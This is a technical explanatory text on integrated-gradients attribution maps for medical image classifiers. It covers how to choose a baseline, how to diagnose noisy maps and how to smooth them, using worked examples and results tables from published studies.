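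A blurred copy of the photograph keeps the overall brightness and colour but loses fine detail. At a microaneurysm a few pixels wide, a wide blur gives a value close to that of the surrounding tissue, so the attribution is close to the +1.0 obtained with a healthy-tissue baseline. Blurring is therefore an easy substitute for a healthy image when lesions are small. Xu and colleagues applied a related method to retinopathy, but they blurred the image progressively along the path, so they needed no separate baseline.

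However, the middle of a large lesion, such as a wide haemorrhage, is still dark after blurring, so its attribution shrinks towards zero while the edge stays bright on the map. The map may then show an outline even if the classifier responds to the whole area. Sturmfels and colleagues describe this as a bias towards high-frequency information, because pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change when blurred.

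A baseline of random noise doesn't favour any one colour. The EEG study ran integrated gradients a second time with a baseline of Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as the training data. This noise keeps the general statistics of a recording but not its patterns over time.

However, a single noise image makes the attribution map noisy. If each baseline pixel takes a random value between 0 and 1, the haemorrhage pixel in the example gets an attribution of 2(x′ − 0.1), which ranges from −0.2 to +1.8. Across a uniformly dark haemorrhage, about one pixel in ten would get a negative attribution purely because of the random draw. Averaging the maps from many noise images brings each of these pixels to about +0.8, but the noise images are still as unlike the network's training images as a black image is.

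### The average healthy scan

In Alzheimer's disease, brain tissue shrinks and fluid fills the space. *Contrastive self-supervised learning for neurodegenerative disorder classification* (Gryshchuk, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used a type of MRI scan on which this fluid is dark, so a black baseline would give little attribution to much of the area where tissue was lost. The paper instead used the average scan of cognitively normal people as the baseline. Its network distinguished Alzheimer's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia and normal brains with a balanced accuracy of 78%.

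Gryshchuk and colleagues' maps, averaged over correctly classified patients, highlighted the hippocampus for Alzheimer's disease, and the insula and frontal lobe for frontotemporal dementia. The clinical literature associates these regions with each disease. But they had smoothed and thresholded the maps for display, and they describe the attributions as somewhat dispersed across the brain, which they suggest may be due to the network's training method. The baseline may also have contributed, because their software aligned the scans to a common template without bending individual folds into place, so each patient's normal anatomy still differs from the average.

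This mismatch would be worse in the eye, where blood vessels branch differently in every person. An average of healthy photographs would contain almost no distinct vessels, so every vessel in a patient's photograph would differ from it. *Interpretable Retinal Disease Prediction Using Biology-Informed Heterogeneous Graph Representations* (2025) reduces the mismatch by representing the retina as a graph of connected nodes. The baseline for each node is the average of the most similar nodes of the same type in the training set, which allows for normal variation with distance from the centre of vision. But if those nodes come from diseased eyes, the baseline will contain the disease.

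### Expected Gradients

Instead of averaging the images, one can average the maps. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced Expected Gradients, which uses many training images as baselines:

EG_i(x) = E[(x_i − x′_i) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i]

E stands for the average over random training images x′ and random positions α between 0 and 1. For each sample, the software picks an image and a position, computes the gradient at that point on the path from the image to the input x, and multiplies it by the difference between the pixel's value in x and its value in x′. The attributions add up to F(x) minus the average output for the training images. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the sum converges more slowly than with a single baseline, because the samples must cover both the path and the range of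 training images.

The attribution depends on the mix of training images used as baselines. If 80% show healthy tissue where the patient has a haemorrhage and 20% show an equally dark haemorrhage, the attribution in the example is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. If half show a haemorrhage, it falls to 0.5. Common findings therefore look weaker than rare ones, unless the developer draws baselines only from healthy patients.

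Erion and colleagues found that Expected Gradients scored higher than integrated gradients on 17 of 18 benchmarks with synthetic data, mostly by small margins. Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020) chose Expected Gradients in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* because they were unsure what a reasonable baseline for a medical image would be. They suspected that pneumonia classifiers rely on the direction in which the X-rays passed through the chest, since sicker patients are more often imaged front to back with a portable scanner.

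To see how an image reveals the direction of the X-rays, Janizek and colleagues trained a network to predict it, and the network was correct on every test image. Its Expected Gradients map highlighted text and side markers, but also pixels throughout the image, including the lungs. If a pneumonia classifier's map highlights the lungs, the attributions there could therefore reflect either the disease or the direction of the X-rays. The researchers concluded that such maps can help to reveal a shortcut but can hardly rule one out.

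The spread may be faithful, because the direction changes the relative size of organs everywhere in the image. But the baselines can also cause spread, because a random training X-ray shows another patient's ribs and heart and so differs from the image almost everywhere. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that Expected Gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background.

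### A healthy version of the same image

An ideal baseline would differ from the original image only where the disease is. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) try to generate such a baseline using a counterfactual, an artificial image of how the same patient's scan might look without the disease.

They distinguish two definitions of absence. Basic missingness requires only that the classifier's output for the disease be near neutral. Semantic missingness requires three things of a baseline:

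1. The output for the disease is near neutral.
2. The baseline is a plausible medical image.
3. The baseline is close to the patient's image.

A black image fails the second and third conditions. It does particularly badly when the disease appears as dark pixels. In manometry, a catheter measures pressure along the oesophagus during swallowing, and weak contractions show up as low values. In pneumothorax, air around the collapsed lung can appear as a dark region. In both cases the diseased pixels are close to the black baseline, so they receive little or no attribution.

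### What the propositions prove

Proposition 1 assumes a differentiable classifier and a perfect counterfactual, which is an image that gets a neutral output from the classifier and differs from the original only in the pixels responsible for the prediction. All other pixels then get an attribution of zero, and the attributions of the responsible pixels add up to the whole difference in output between the two images.

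The proof relies only on x_i − x′_i being zero wherever the two images agree, so it applies to any two images that differ in a single region. If a baseline removed only the text marker from an X-ray, for example, the entire attribution would fall on the marker. The proposition therefore describes what a correct baseline would achieve, but it provides no way to check whether a generated image is correct.

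Proposition 2 covers imperfect baselines. If CF* is the perfect counterfactual and b is any other baseline, then

‖IG(x; b) − IG(x; CF*)‖ ≤ (L/2 × ‖x − CF*‖ + G) × ‖b − CF*‖

The bars denote Euclidean distance between vectors of pixel values. The proposition assumes that gradients change at a rate of at most L between the images involved, and that no single pixel's gradient exceeds G along the paths. Moving the baseline changes the factor x_i − x′_i, causing an error limited by G, and the images along the path, causing an error limited by L.

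In the haemorrhage example, the gradient is constant, so L is 0 and G is 2. Black is 0.6 away from healthy tissue, so the bound is 1.2, which equals the difference between −0.2 and +1.0. In a real network, the bound is only a worst case, so a closer baseline can still give a less accurate map. ReLU networks break the first assumption because their gradients jump.

Geiger and colleagues tested the relationship in an experiment with a known answer. They inserted tumour-shaped objects into half of a set of healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect them. The original scans, without the objects, were perfect counterfactuals. As they moved the baseline from these scans through generated approximations to a black image, the attribution maps gradually matched the inserted objects less well.

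### Generating and testing the baselines

For real patients, Geiger and colleagues built two generators. The first, a variational autoencoder (VAE), compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. They adjusted the code step by step until the classifier gave the reconstruction a 99% probability of being normal, or until 50 steps had passed. The second, a diffusion model, adds noise to the patient's image and then removes it in a way that steers the result towards the healthy class, without using the classifier.

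They compared the baselines on images on which experts had marked the disease: 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays with pneumothorax and 277 brain MRI images with tumours. The table gives the share of total attribution that fell outside the marked region, so lower is better.

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| White | 88% | 90% | 84% |
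| Blurred | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Uniform noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| Average healthy image | 81% | 91% | 83% |
| Expected Gradients | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Diffusion counterfactual | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| VAE counterfactual | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The counterfactual baselines did best overall, but the gains were modest. Even with the best baseline, 85% of the attribution on the chest X-rays lay outside the marked region. Simple blurring did slightly better than the VAE on those X-rays. A black baseline worked fairly well on the brain scans, where the tumours are mostly bright, and a white one did badly.

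The area under the precision-recall curve also measures how well the strongest attributions coincide with the marks (1 is perfect). Replacing the black baseline with the best single counterfactual raised it from 0.19 to 0.32 for manometry, from 0.39 to 0.44 or 0.45 for brain MRI, and from 0.12 to 0.15 for chest X-rays, where a white baseline also reached 0.15.

A map made by subtracting the generated image from the original, without using gradients, had 87% to 97% of its content outside the marks. The classifier's gradients therefore contribute something that the generator alone does not.

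These results concern clinical agreement. Geiger and colleagues also replaced highly attributed pixels and tracked the classifier's confidence, but the results depended on the replacement value, so they decided not to rely on this test. It is still unclear whether counterfactual baselines also make maps more faithful to the classifier.

### When the generator changes the wrong thing

Unchanged pixels get no attribution, so a map can only highlight what the generator changes. Suppose a pneumothorax classifier relies on chest drains. If few healthy training images contain a drain, the generator may remove the drain along with the disease, and the map will then show the shortcut. A more precise generator would repair the lung but leave the drain in place, so the drain would get zero attribution and the shortcut would not appear on the map. Running the classifier on the generated image exposes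 this problem. If the classifier still detects a pneumothorax in a lung that looks healthy, something in the unchanged part of the image must be responsible.

Generators also change things that have nothing to do with the disease. In the X-rays, the average change per pixel was about twice as large inside the marked region as outside it. If the region fills 5% of the image, about 90% of the total change is still outside it. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that their generators sometimes failed to produce realistic images, especially for chest X-rays.

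Retinal photographs would be a harder test, because the diffusion model worked on images of 128 by 128 pixels, and a microaneurysm is almost invisible at that resolution. A generator for early retinopathy would need a much higher resolution to remove microaneurysms cleanly.

The VAE raises a different concern, because its search for a baseline is guided by the classifier that the map is supposed to explain. The search changes whatever raises the classifier's probability of "normal", whether or not that is the disease. The altered pixels tend to differ greatly from the baseline and to have large gradients, so they get large attributions. Such a map may fairly describe what would change the classifier's output, but using it as evidence that the classifier recognises disease is circular. Aiming for a 99% probability of "normal" also goes further than the neutral output that the definition requires.

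Geiger and colleagues answer that the diffusion model, which doesn't use the classifier, also beat the black baseline on all three kinds of image. This is a good answer for X-rays and brain scans, where the diffusion model did about as well as the VAE or better. It is weaker for manometry, where the diffusion model raised the precision-recall score from 0.19 to only 0.23, less than a third of the VAE's gain. The VAE may simply have produced better manometry images. Its images were closer to real healthy recordings by Geiger and colleagues' measure of realism, but that measure compares images using the classifier's internal features, so it isn't independent of the classifier either.

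### Contrastive Integrated Gradients for pathology slides

For whole-slide images, the baseline consists of embeddings, and no embedding corresponds to black. Vu and colleagues argue that a vector of zeros may carry an unintended meaning, that the average embedding is biased towards the most common class, and that random patches may come from the same class as the slide. For a tumour slide, they therefore sample the baseline patches from 30 slides without tumours.

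Their method, Contrastive Integrated Gradients, explains the squared logit distance from this baseline:

CIG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂‖f(x′ + α(x − x′)) − f(x′)‖²/∂x_i dα

Here f is the list of logits. In a linear network, the contrastive map equals the sum of the ordinary maps for all the logits, each multiplied by the change in that logit. If the tumour logit rises by 3 and the normal logit falls by 2, the contrastive map is 3 times the tumour map minus 2 times the normal map. A patch that raises the tumour logit and lowers the normal logit therefore gets a positive contribution from both terms.

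To compare methods, Vu and colleagues started with patches from the opposite class and inserted the slide's own patches, highest attributions first. A score near 1 means the classifier reached the correct label early. They tested two classifiers, the attention-based CLAM and a simpler network (MLP). The table shows selected results with standard deviations.

| Slides | Classifier | Integrated gradients | Contrastive |
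|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer in lymph nodes | CLAM | 0.891 ± 0.261 | 0.950 ± 0.166 |
| Breast cancer in lymph nodes | MLP | 0.962 ± 0.146 | 0.965 ± 0.128 |
| Clear cell kidney cancer | CLAM | 0.729 ± 0.377 | 0.776 ± 0.297 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma | CLAM | 0.162 ± 0.131 | 0.312 ± 0.184 |
| Squamous cell lung cancer | CLAM | 0.396 ± 0.355 | 0.603 ± 0.315 |

The contrastive method has the higher average in every row, but the scores vary widely between slides. In the first row, the gap is 0.059 and the standard deviations are 0.261 and 0.166. The gap may still reflect a real difference, since both methods were applied to the same slides and one could be slightly better on nearly all of them. Checking this requires the difference for each slide, which averages and standard deviations don't provide.

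The scores are also weak evidence about the baseline, because both methods used the same one. In the first row's setting, the plain gradient, which needs no baseline, scored 0.893, almost the same as integrated gradients. The improvement therefore seems to come from the changed output, not from the opposite-class patches.

### Choosing and reporting a baseline

Sturmfels and colleagues ended their comparison without naming a best baseline, and the medical results give no reason to expect one. The choice depends on the finding and on the question the map should answer. A workable procedure is as follows:

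1. Write down the comparison in words, for example "this retina compared with the same retina without lesions".
2. Check the pixel values of the expected findings, after the software has scaled them, and reject any baseline that matches them.
3. Run the classifier on the baseline and record the output for every class. A high score for the disease means that the baseline does not represent its absence.
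4. If the baseline is a generated image, ask a clinician to inspect the difference between it and the original.
5. Repeat the calculation with a second baseline that has a different weakness, and compare the location and sign of each highlighted region.

When no well-tested generator is available for early retinopathy, a blurred copy of the image is a sensible first choice, provided that the blur is much wider than the lesions. Expected Gradients with healthy photographs could be the second choice. It avoids blurring's weakness with large lesions, but the vessels in the healthy photographs don't line up with the patient's, a problem that blurring doesn't have.

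If a region's attribution has the same sign under both baselines, that sign is less likely to be an artefact of either one. If the sign changes, both maps may still be correct, as with the haemorrhage whose attributions were −0.2 and +1.0. A description of the region should then compare it with both baselines, such as "darker than healthy tissue, but lighter than black".

Innani and colleagues recommend that pathology studies state their baseline explicitly, because readers need it to reproduce a map. A report should give the baseline's pixel values before and after scaling, rather than just calling it "zero". It should also give the width of any blur, the number and diagnoses of any reference images, and F(x′). For random baselines, it should add the random seed, and for generated ones, the generator's training data and whether the classifier guided the generator.

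## Finding out why an attribution map is noisy

A correct calculation with a sensible baseline can still produce an unreadable map. Li, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Case Study*, trained a network to grade retinal photographs and explained its grades with integrated gradients, using 50 steps and a mid-grey baseline. They expected lesions to stand out as areas of large positive attribution, but even in photographs that the network had correctly given the highest grade, the strong attributions were scattered and lesions were hard to tell from minor fluctuations. The sign often flipped between neighbouring pixels, and separate maps of positive and negative attributions largely coincided.

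Attribution noise means scattered or sign-flipping attributions that don't form stable regions. It has several causes, and a fix for one may not help with another.

### Attributing to intermediate layers

Li and colleagues suggested that the gradient of a single pixel is too local to reflect the contribution of the whole lesion around it. They therefore started from the neurons of an intermediate layer:

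1. Run the baseline and the photograph through the network and record the activations of the layer's neurons.
2. Attribute the output to these neurons with the usual formula.
3. Keep only the neurons with the most positive and the most negative attributions, no more than 1,000 of them.
4. For each of these neurons, compute a pixel map that explains its activation.
5. Add up the pixel maps, weighting each by its neuron's attribution.

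For correctly graded photographs of the highest grade, most highlighted regions now matched lesions, apart from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The researchers judged this visually themselves. The maps still missed some important lesions, and processing each photograph took four hours on a desktop processor. The weighted maps also no longer add up to the change in the output.

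The improvement doesn't prove that locality was the cause, because the procedure also discards most of the neurons, which would thin out a map whatever caused the noise. The classifier may also have contributed to the noise. By Li and colleagues' counts, it detected retinopathy in only 4,373 of the 14,042 test photographs that had it.

### An exact map that looks like noise

Li and colleagues thought that positive and negative regions should not coincide, since lesions are evidence for disease and normal vessels are evidence against it. But neighbouring pixels can have opposite signs even when the calculation is exact. Take a function of two neighbouring pixels:

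F = x1 + x2 + 0.01 × sin(1000(x1 − x2))

The last term is a ripple that never moves F more than 0.01 away from x1 + x2, but it oscillates so rapidly that its gradient is large. For the image (0.5, 0.5) and a baseline of zeros, the two pixels stay equal along the whole path, so the gradients are constant at 11 and −9. The attributions are 5.5 and −4.5, which add up to 1, as completeness requires.

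Raising x2 to 0.51, a change of about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, increases the output only from 1.00 to 1.015, but the attributions become 0.23 and 0.79. Both maps are exact, so using more integration steps wouldn't change them.

### Too few steps or a poor baseline

With few steps, each pixel's average gradient depends on which points along the path the software samples. If the gradients at these points varied independently, the error would shrink with the square root of the number of steps, so halving the error would take four times as many steps. The completeness check can miss such errors, so it is better to test for them by doubling the steps and seeing whether the map changes.

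Li and colleagues considered 50 steps precise enough but did not report a completeness error. Their printed formula also starts the path at the photograph and moves away from the baseline. This is probably a misprint, but a completeness check would normally reveal the same mistake in a program.

Their mid-grey baseline may explain some of the sign flips. Before training, they subtracted a heavily blurred copy of each photograph from the original, which left evenly coloured tissue close to mid-grey. Slight texture then puts one pixel just above the baseline and its neighbour just below, so the factor x_i − x′_i changes sign between them even if their gradients are the same.

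You can check for this by displaying the average gradients before the software multiplies them by x_i − x′_i. If their signs are stable where the attributions change sign, the sign changes come from the baseline. You can also test this with a second baseline.

### Gradients that lose their correlation with depth

In a deep network, the gradients for two inputs may have almost nothing in common. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this in ReLU networks with random weights in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. The gradient is a sum over the routes through the network on which every unit is active. They assumed that each input activates half of the units in a layer and that a quarter of the units are active for both inputs. Half of the units active for one input are then also active for the other, so the share of common routes halves with every layer. After L layers, the correlation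 between the two gradients is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

Residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input, are much less affected. With the usual normalisation, their correlation falls roughly in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. For 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 or 0.1, depending on how strongly the network scales down each layer's contribution.

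In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) list shattering among the reasons for noisy maps and say that the irregularity comes from training. The theorem by Balduzzi and colleagues is weak support for that claim because it describes untrained networks, and they expected shattering to decrease during training. Neighbouring images on an integration path also share far more active units than the theorem assumes.

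In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved an image a short distance in a random direction. The image looked the same throughout and a trained network continued to classify it correctly, but the gradients of a single pixel's three colour channels fluctuated strongly.

The corresponding check for a medical classifier is to compute the correlation between gradient maps at adjacent positions on the path. If the correlation is close to zero even with several hundred steps, the gradients change too quickly between steps for the sum to approximate the integral accurately.

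### Spikes where the output is flat

Integrated gradients is supposed to collect gradients from the part of the path where the output rises. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 2,500 everyday photographs. The study split each path where the logit had completed 90% of its total change, and made a separate map for each part. The table gives each map's size (Euclidean norm) and its similarity to the full map (1 means the same pattern).

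| Network | Split point, as share of path | Size of flat-part map ÷ steep-part map | Similarity of steep part to full map | Similarity of flat part to full map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.8 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.7 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The attributions from the flat part add up to only 10% of the change in the logit, yet they dominate the full map. This can happen because large positive and negative attributions cancel in the sum but still show in the map. The maps from the flat part also looked noisier, and they changed more when the researchers slightly altered the image. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) likewise describes gradients from the saturated region as low-quality.

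Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the model's output and the size of the gradient along the path. If the output levels off early while the gradient stays large, saturation is a likely source of the noise. A photograph of an eye with advanced retinopathy could show this pattern, since its score may level off long before the path reaches the full image.

A cleaner probability map is not evidence against this cause, because when the classifier is confident, the softmax can suppress the noise from the flat part even though the logit's gradients remain irregular.

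### Differences between training runs

Training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 copies of a ResNet18 on the same everyday photographs. The copies were about equally accurate, between 87.4% and 89.1%, but their maps differed considerably.

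The researchers divided the size of the average map by the size of the variation around it. For integrated gradients, this signal-to-noise ratio was between 0.58 and 0.74 across three networks and two image collections, so the variation was larger than the average map. A ratio of 0.7 implies a similarity of about 0.33 between the maps of two copies. Grad-CAM at the last layer had a higher ratio, 2.4 for ResNet18 on the same photographs, but its maps are much coarser.

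In further experiments with plain gradients, maps were more consistent in wider networks and less consistent in deeper or more nonlinear ones. Giving every copy the same starting weights raised the ratio from 0.69 to 0.83. Medical classifiers often start from the same pretrained weights, so they may vary somewhat less than the networks in the main experiment. However, the order of the training images alone is enough to cause differences.

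To check whether the noise depends on the random seed used in training, one can train a second network with a different seed and compare the two networks' maps for photographs they grade alike. Averaging the maps of 30 networks would raise the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5-fold. The average shows what the networks have in common, which is useful for studying a disease, but it doesn't explain the decision of the one network that a clinic uses, whose map may already be accurate.

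### Invisible changes to the image

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered 512 everyday photographs in ways that a viewer would not notice and that did not change the predicted label. When they randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 brightness levels, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. Changes designed to disrupt the map did more damage, and in one example moved the highlights from a truck to a cloud above it. Of the three methods tested, integrated gradients was the hardest to disrupt.

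The top-1,000 measure is strict, because a highlight that moves by one pixel within the same lesion counts as a complete miss. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random changes altered local areas of the maps but did not substantially alter their overall shape.

They explain the fragility by curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a limit for integrated gradients in a one-layer model, where F = H(w·x) for a smooth function H and a list of weights w:

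change in map ≤ (A‖w‖ + ½B‖w‖² × ‖x − x′‖) × change in image

A is the steepest slope of H and B is its greatest curvature. When the curvature is high, a small change in the image can cause a large change in the map, and a more distant baseline raises the limit on that change further. ReLU networks have sharp corners where the curvature is infinite, so the formula doesn't limit how much their maps can change.

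One can test whether a map is sensitive to noise in the photograph by adding slight random noise, confirming that the logit barely changes, and computing the map again. Scanners also add noise, so a map that changes substantially in this test could also change between two photographs of the same eye.

### Defect or true report

Researchers disagree about whether attribution noise is a fault of the explanation or an accurate description of an irregular classifier. Smilkov and colleagues said that nobody could decide between these possibilities in advance, but they leaned towards the first, suspecting that the noise comes from essentially meaningless local variations in the gradient. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls the question uncertain.

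Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tried to show that plain gradient maps can be misleading. They trained a network on images with one corner replaced by random pixels, which carry no information about the label. The network's gradient maps were still nonzero in that corner. They argue that networks do not filter out irrelevant features, and that small gradients for these features grow as backpropagation multiplies them layer by layer.

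However, a feature can be useless for predicting the label and still influence the network. If the random corner slightly shifts the score, a nonzero gradient there is correct. The experiment shows that a highlighted pixel may not help predict the label, but it doesn't show that the map is wrong about the network.

Miglani and colleagues found better evidence of a defect. They removed pixels in order of attribution and compared the effect of starting with the highest-ranked pixels with that of starting with the lowest-ranked. For Inception-v3, the difference was 0.28 with the map from the steep part of the path and 0.16 with the noisier map from the flat part. The noisier map was thus a poorer guide to which pixels mattered, although an image with pixels removed is unlike anything the network has trained on.

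Ghorbani and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the maps correctly measure sensitivity before and after an invisible change, and that the network itself is fragile. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, add that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels. In those cases, smoothing replaces the network with a simpler stand-in, and they call the resulting loss of faithfulness an "explanation gap". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that averaging signed gradients over noisy copies of an image gives the exact gradient of a smoothed model. Averaging their absolute values doesn't give the gradient of any smoothed model.

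In the two-pixel example, the attributions of 5.5 and −4.5 are exact, but they mostly describe a ripple that changes the output by at most 0.01. Smoothing removes the ripple and gives each pixel 0.5, which is a better answer for someone who wants to know where the output of 1 came from. If the ripple were large enough to change a diagnosis, smoothing would hide a serious weakness in the model.

Cleaning therefore makes the map more useful when the irregularity has a negligible effect on the output. If the effect is large, the cleaned map describes a steadier classifier than the one in use, and retraining the network is the better remedy. In either case, a developer should keep the raw map and say which function the cleaned one explains.

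### Evidence from robust training

Adversarial training teaches a network to correctly classify images that have been slightly altered to mislead it. If the same attribution formula produces cleaner maps for such a network, part of the original noise must have come from the original network. Smilkov and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added random noise to the training images instead.

Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on three sets of non-medical images. Adversarial training concentrated the integrated gradients maps on fewer pixels in all three sets. In one, the Gini index (0 for an even spread, near 1 for extreme concentration) rose from 0.61 to 0.71. The maps also became more stable when the researchers added noise to the images. But they changed more relative to changes in the logits, and accuracy on ordinary images fell, in the worst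 case from 96.3% to 70.8%, a loss that would be hard to accept in a diagnostic product.

The medical evidence is more encouraging. Najafi, Morsali and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Diagnostics*, adapted one standard and five robust networks to detect fractures in X-rays, retraining only the last layer. Worst-case changes of at most 4/255 of the brightness range reduced the standard network's accuracy from 93.5% to zero and the most robust network's from 99.2% to 87.0%. The standard network's irregularity was clearly large enough to change its predictions, at least in the directions an attacker would choose.

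Orthopaedic surgeons marked the fractures on 69 X-rays. The strongest 5% of pixels in the integrated gradients maps covered 29.1% of the marked points for the most robust network and 3.6% for the standard one. Pixels chosen at random would cover about 5%, so the standard network's maps did no better than chance. The networks also differed in architecture and in accuracy on unaltered X-rays, so robust training may not account for the whole gap. The comparison also measures agreement with the surgeons, which can improve without the map becoming more faithful to the network.

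### A diagnostic sequence

The following checks distinguish most of these causes. Comparing signed maps with the same similarity measure in every check shows which change alters the map most.

1. **Completeness gap.** Run the completeness check, and increase the number of steps if the error exceeds about 5%. If the gap remains, look for a programming error.
2. **Doubled steps.** Repeat the calculation with twice as many steps until the map stops changing. Noise that remains is not numerical. Plot the output and the gradient size along the path to see whether the flat part dominates.
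3. **Second baseline.** Repeat with a baseline that has a different weakness, and also inspect the average gradients before the multiplication by x_i − x′_i. Signs that flip only after the multiplication point to the baseline.
4. **Second training seed.** Retrain the network on the same data and compare maps for photographs that both versions grade alike. Regions that appear in only one version are not a reliable guide to the disease.
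5. **Slightly perturbed input.** Add faint noise to the photograph several times, check that the logit stays nearly constant, and compare the maps. Compare lightly blurred versions too, so that a shift of a pixel or two doesn't count as disagreement.

A hospital that buys a finished product usually can't retrain it and will have to ask the manufacturer for the fourth result. The causes can occur together, so the remaining checks are still worth running after one cause is found.

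### What clustering can hide

Density-based clustering groups highlighted pixels that lie close together and sets isolated ones aside. It can make a map look clean whatever caused the noise, so the checks for the cause should come first. If the map was computed with too few integration steps, clustering may remove the stray pixels, but the attributions inside each cluster are still wrong. If a haemorrhage matches the baseline, its pixels have no attribution to cluster, and the result may be a ring of highlighted pixels around an empty centre.

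Clustering can easily hide flipping signs. If the software clusters absolute values, the two pixels with attributions of 5.5 and −4.5 become one region with a strength of 10, although together they contributed only 1. Spikes from the flat part of the path can also survive clustering wherever they are dense enough to form a group.

Clustering can legitimately smooth out small shifts within a lesion, since the region stays the same when different pixels in it become the brightest. It can't help when a faint change to the image moves the whole region, or when a second training run highlights a different one. It will still draw a clear outline around either region, and a reader can't tell from the outline that another equally accurate network would have highlighted a different region.

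## Reducing noise by changing the calculation

If a map is still noisy with a suitable baseline and enough steps, a developer can change the calculation by averaging many maps, taking a different path from the baseline to the image, or changing the weights that turn gradients into attributions. Researchers have tested these changes almost entirely on everyday photographs, mostly from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web images. None of the comparisons between methods in this section used medical images.

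### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to the image several times, makes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

SG(x) = (1/N) × Σ M(x + ε_n), for n = 1 to N

Here ε_n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The original version averaged plain gradients, but M can be any attribution method. If M is integrated gradients, each noisy copy needs its own path from the baseline. Captum provides this as Noise Tunnel, which wraps its other attribution methods and returns the mean, the mean of the squares or the variance of the resulting attributions.

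The two-pixel function with a ripple shows the effect of averaging. Its exact attributions were 5.5 and −4.5, although the ripple changes the output by at most 0.01. Adding noise of width 0.05 (about 13 brightness levels out of 255) to both pixels brings the average attributions to 0.59 and 0.41, though with only 25 copies each average has a typical sampling error of about 0.13. Noise of width 0.0001 leaves the attributions at about 5.48 and −4.48 because all the copies fall on the same part of the ripple.

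Real networks behave similarly. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* points out that a ReLU network divides the space of images into zones with a constant gradient. If the noise is too weak to move the copies into other zones, they all have the same gradient and averaging has no effect. The size of the zones differs from image to image, so no single noise width suits every image.

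Adding too much noise hides the finding. A faint microaneurysm may differ from the surrounding tissue by less than 0.05, and a classifier that detects small dots may mistake random specks for microaneurysms. This problem is easy to detect because the averaged attributions add up to the average output for the noisy copies minus F(x′). If that average output is well below F(x), the map explains a weaker prediction than the one the doctor sees.

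The main drawback is the extra computation. With 25 copies and 50 steps, one map takes 25 × 50 = 1,250 gradient evaluations instead of 50, and maps for 1,000 photographs take 1.25 million. Myana and colleagues measured 1.6 milliseconds per step for integrated gradients with a ResNet101 on a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, a map takes about two seconds instead of 0.08. A single batch of all 1,250 pictures, at 672 by 672 pixels, would fill 6.8 gigabytes of memory.

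Using fewer steps per noisy copy saves time but can undo the benefit of averaging. Myana and colleagues compared 200 steps on the original image with 20 steps on each of 10 noisy copies, which takes the same number of gradient evaluations. Averaging lowered the estimated noise in the maps for all six networks. They also measured relative instability, the largest ratio of the relative change in the map to the relative change in the image when the image is perturbed slightly. Instability fell for three networks and rose for the other three, from 30 to 141 for ResNet101. It is therefore safer to find how many steps a single map needs and use that many for every copy than to divide a fixed total among the copies.

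### SmoothTaylor

SmoothTaylor needs neither a path nor a baseline. It draws R noisy copies z of the image and averages the gradient at each copy times the difference between the image and the copy:

ST_i(x) = (1/R) × Σ (x_i − z_i) × ∂F(z)/∂x_i

The formula comes from Taylor's theorem, which approximates F(x) by F(z) plus the sum of these products. The attributions therefore add up to roughly F(x) minus the average output for the copies. Since the method requires copies with nearly the same output as the image, that total is close to zero, and the map doesn't account for the score as integrated gradients does.

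The signs are also unreliable. In the haemorrhage example from the discussion of baselines, the gradient is −2 everywhere. The difference x − z is noise with an average of zero, so the attribution of the haemorrhage shrinks towards zero as R grows. With a finite sample, the attribution has a random sign and a size that depends on the gradient. The SmoothTaylor maps show absolute values, which hides the random signs.

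The SmoothTaylor paper compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The researchers tested each map by replacing 30 squares of 15 by 15 pixels with random values, starting with the most highly attributed, and tracking the class score as it fell. They also measured how much neighbouring pixels in the map differed. Both columns show results for the network DenseNet121, and lower numbers are better.

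| Method | Gradient evaluations | Score remaining | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 50 | 23.63 | 1.52 |
| Integrated gradients, one noise baseline | 50 | 21.51 | 1.62 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 noise baselines | 1,000 | 21.43 | 1.39 |
| SmoothTaylor, σ = 0.5 | 200 | 21.13 | 1.16 |

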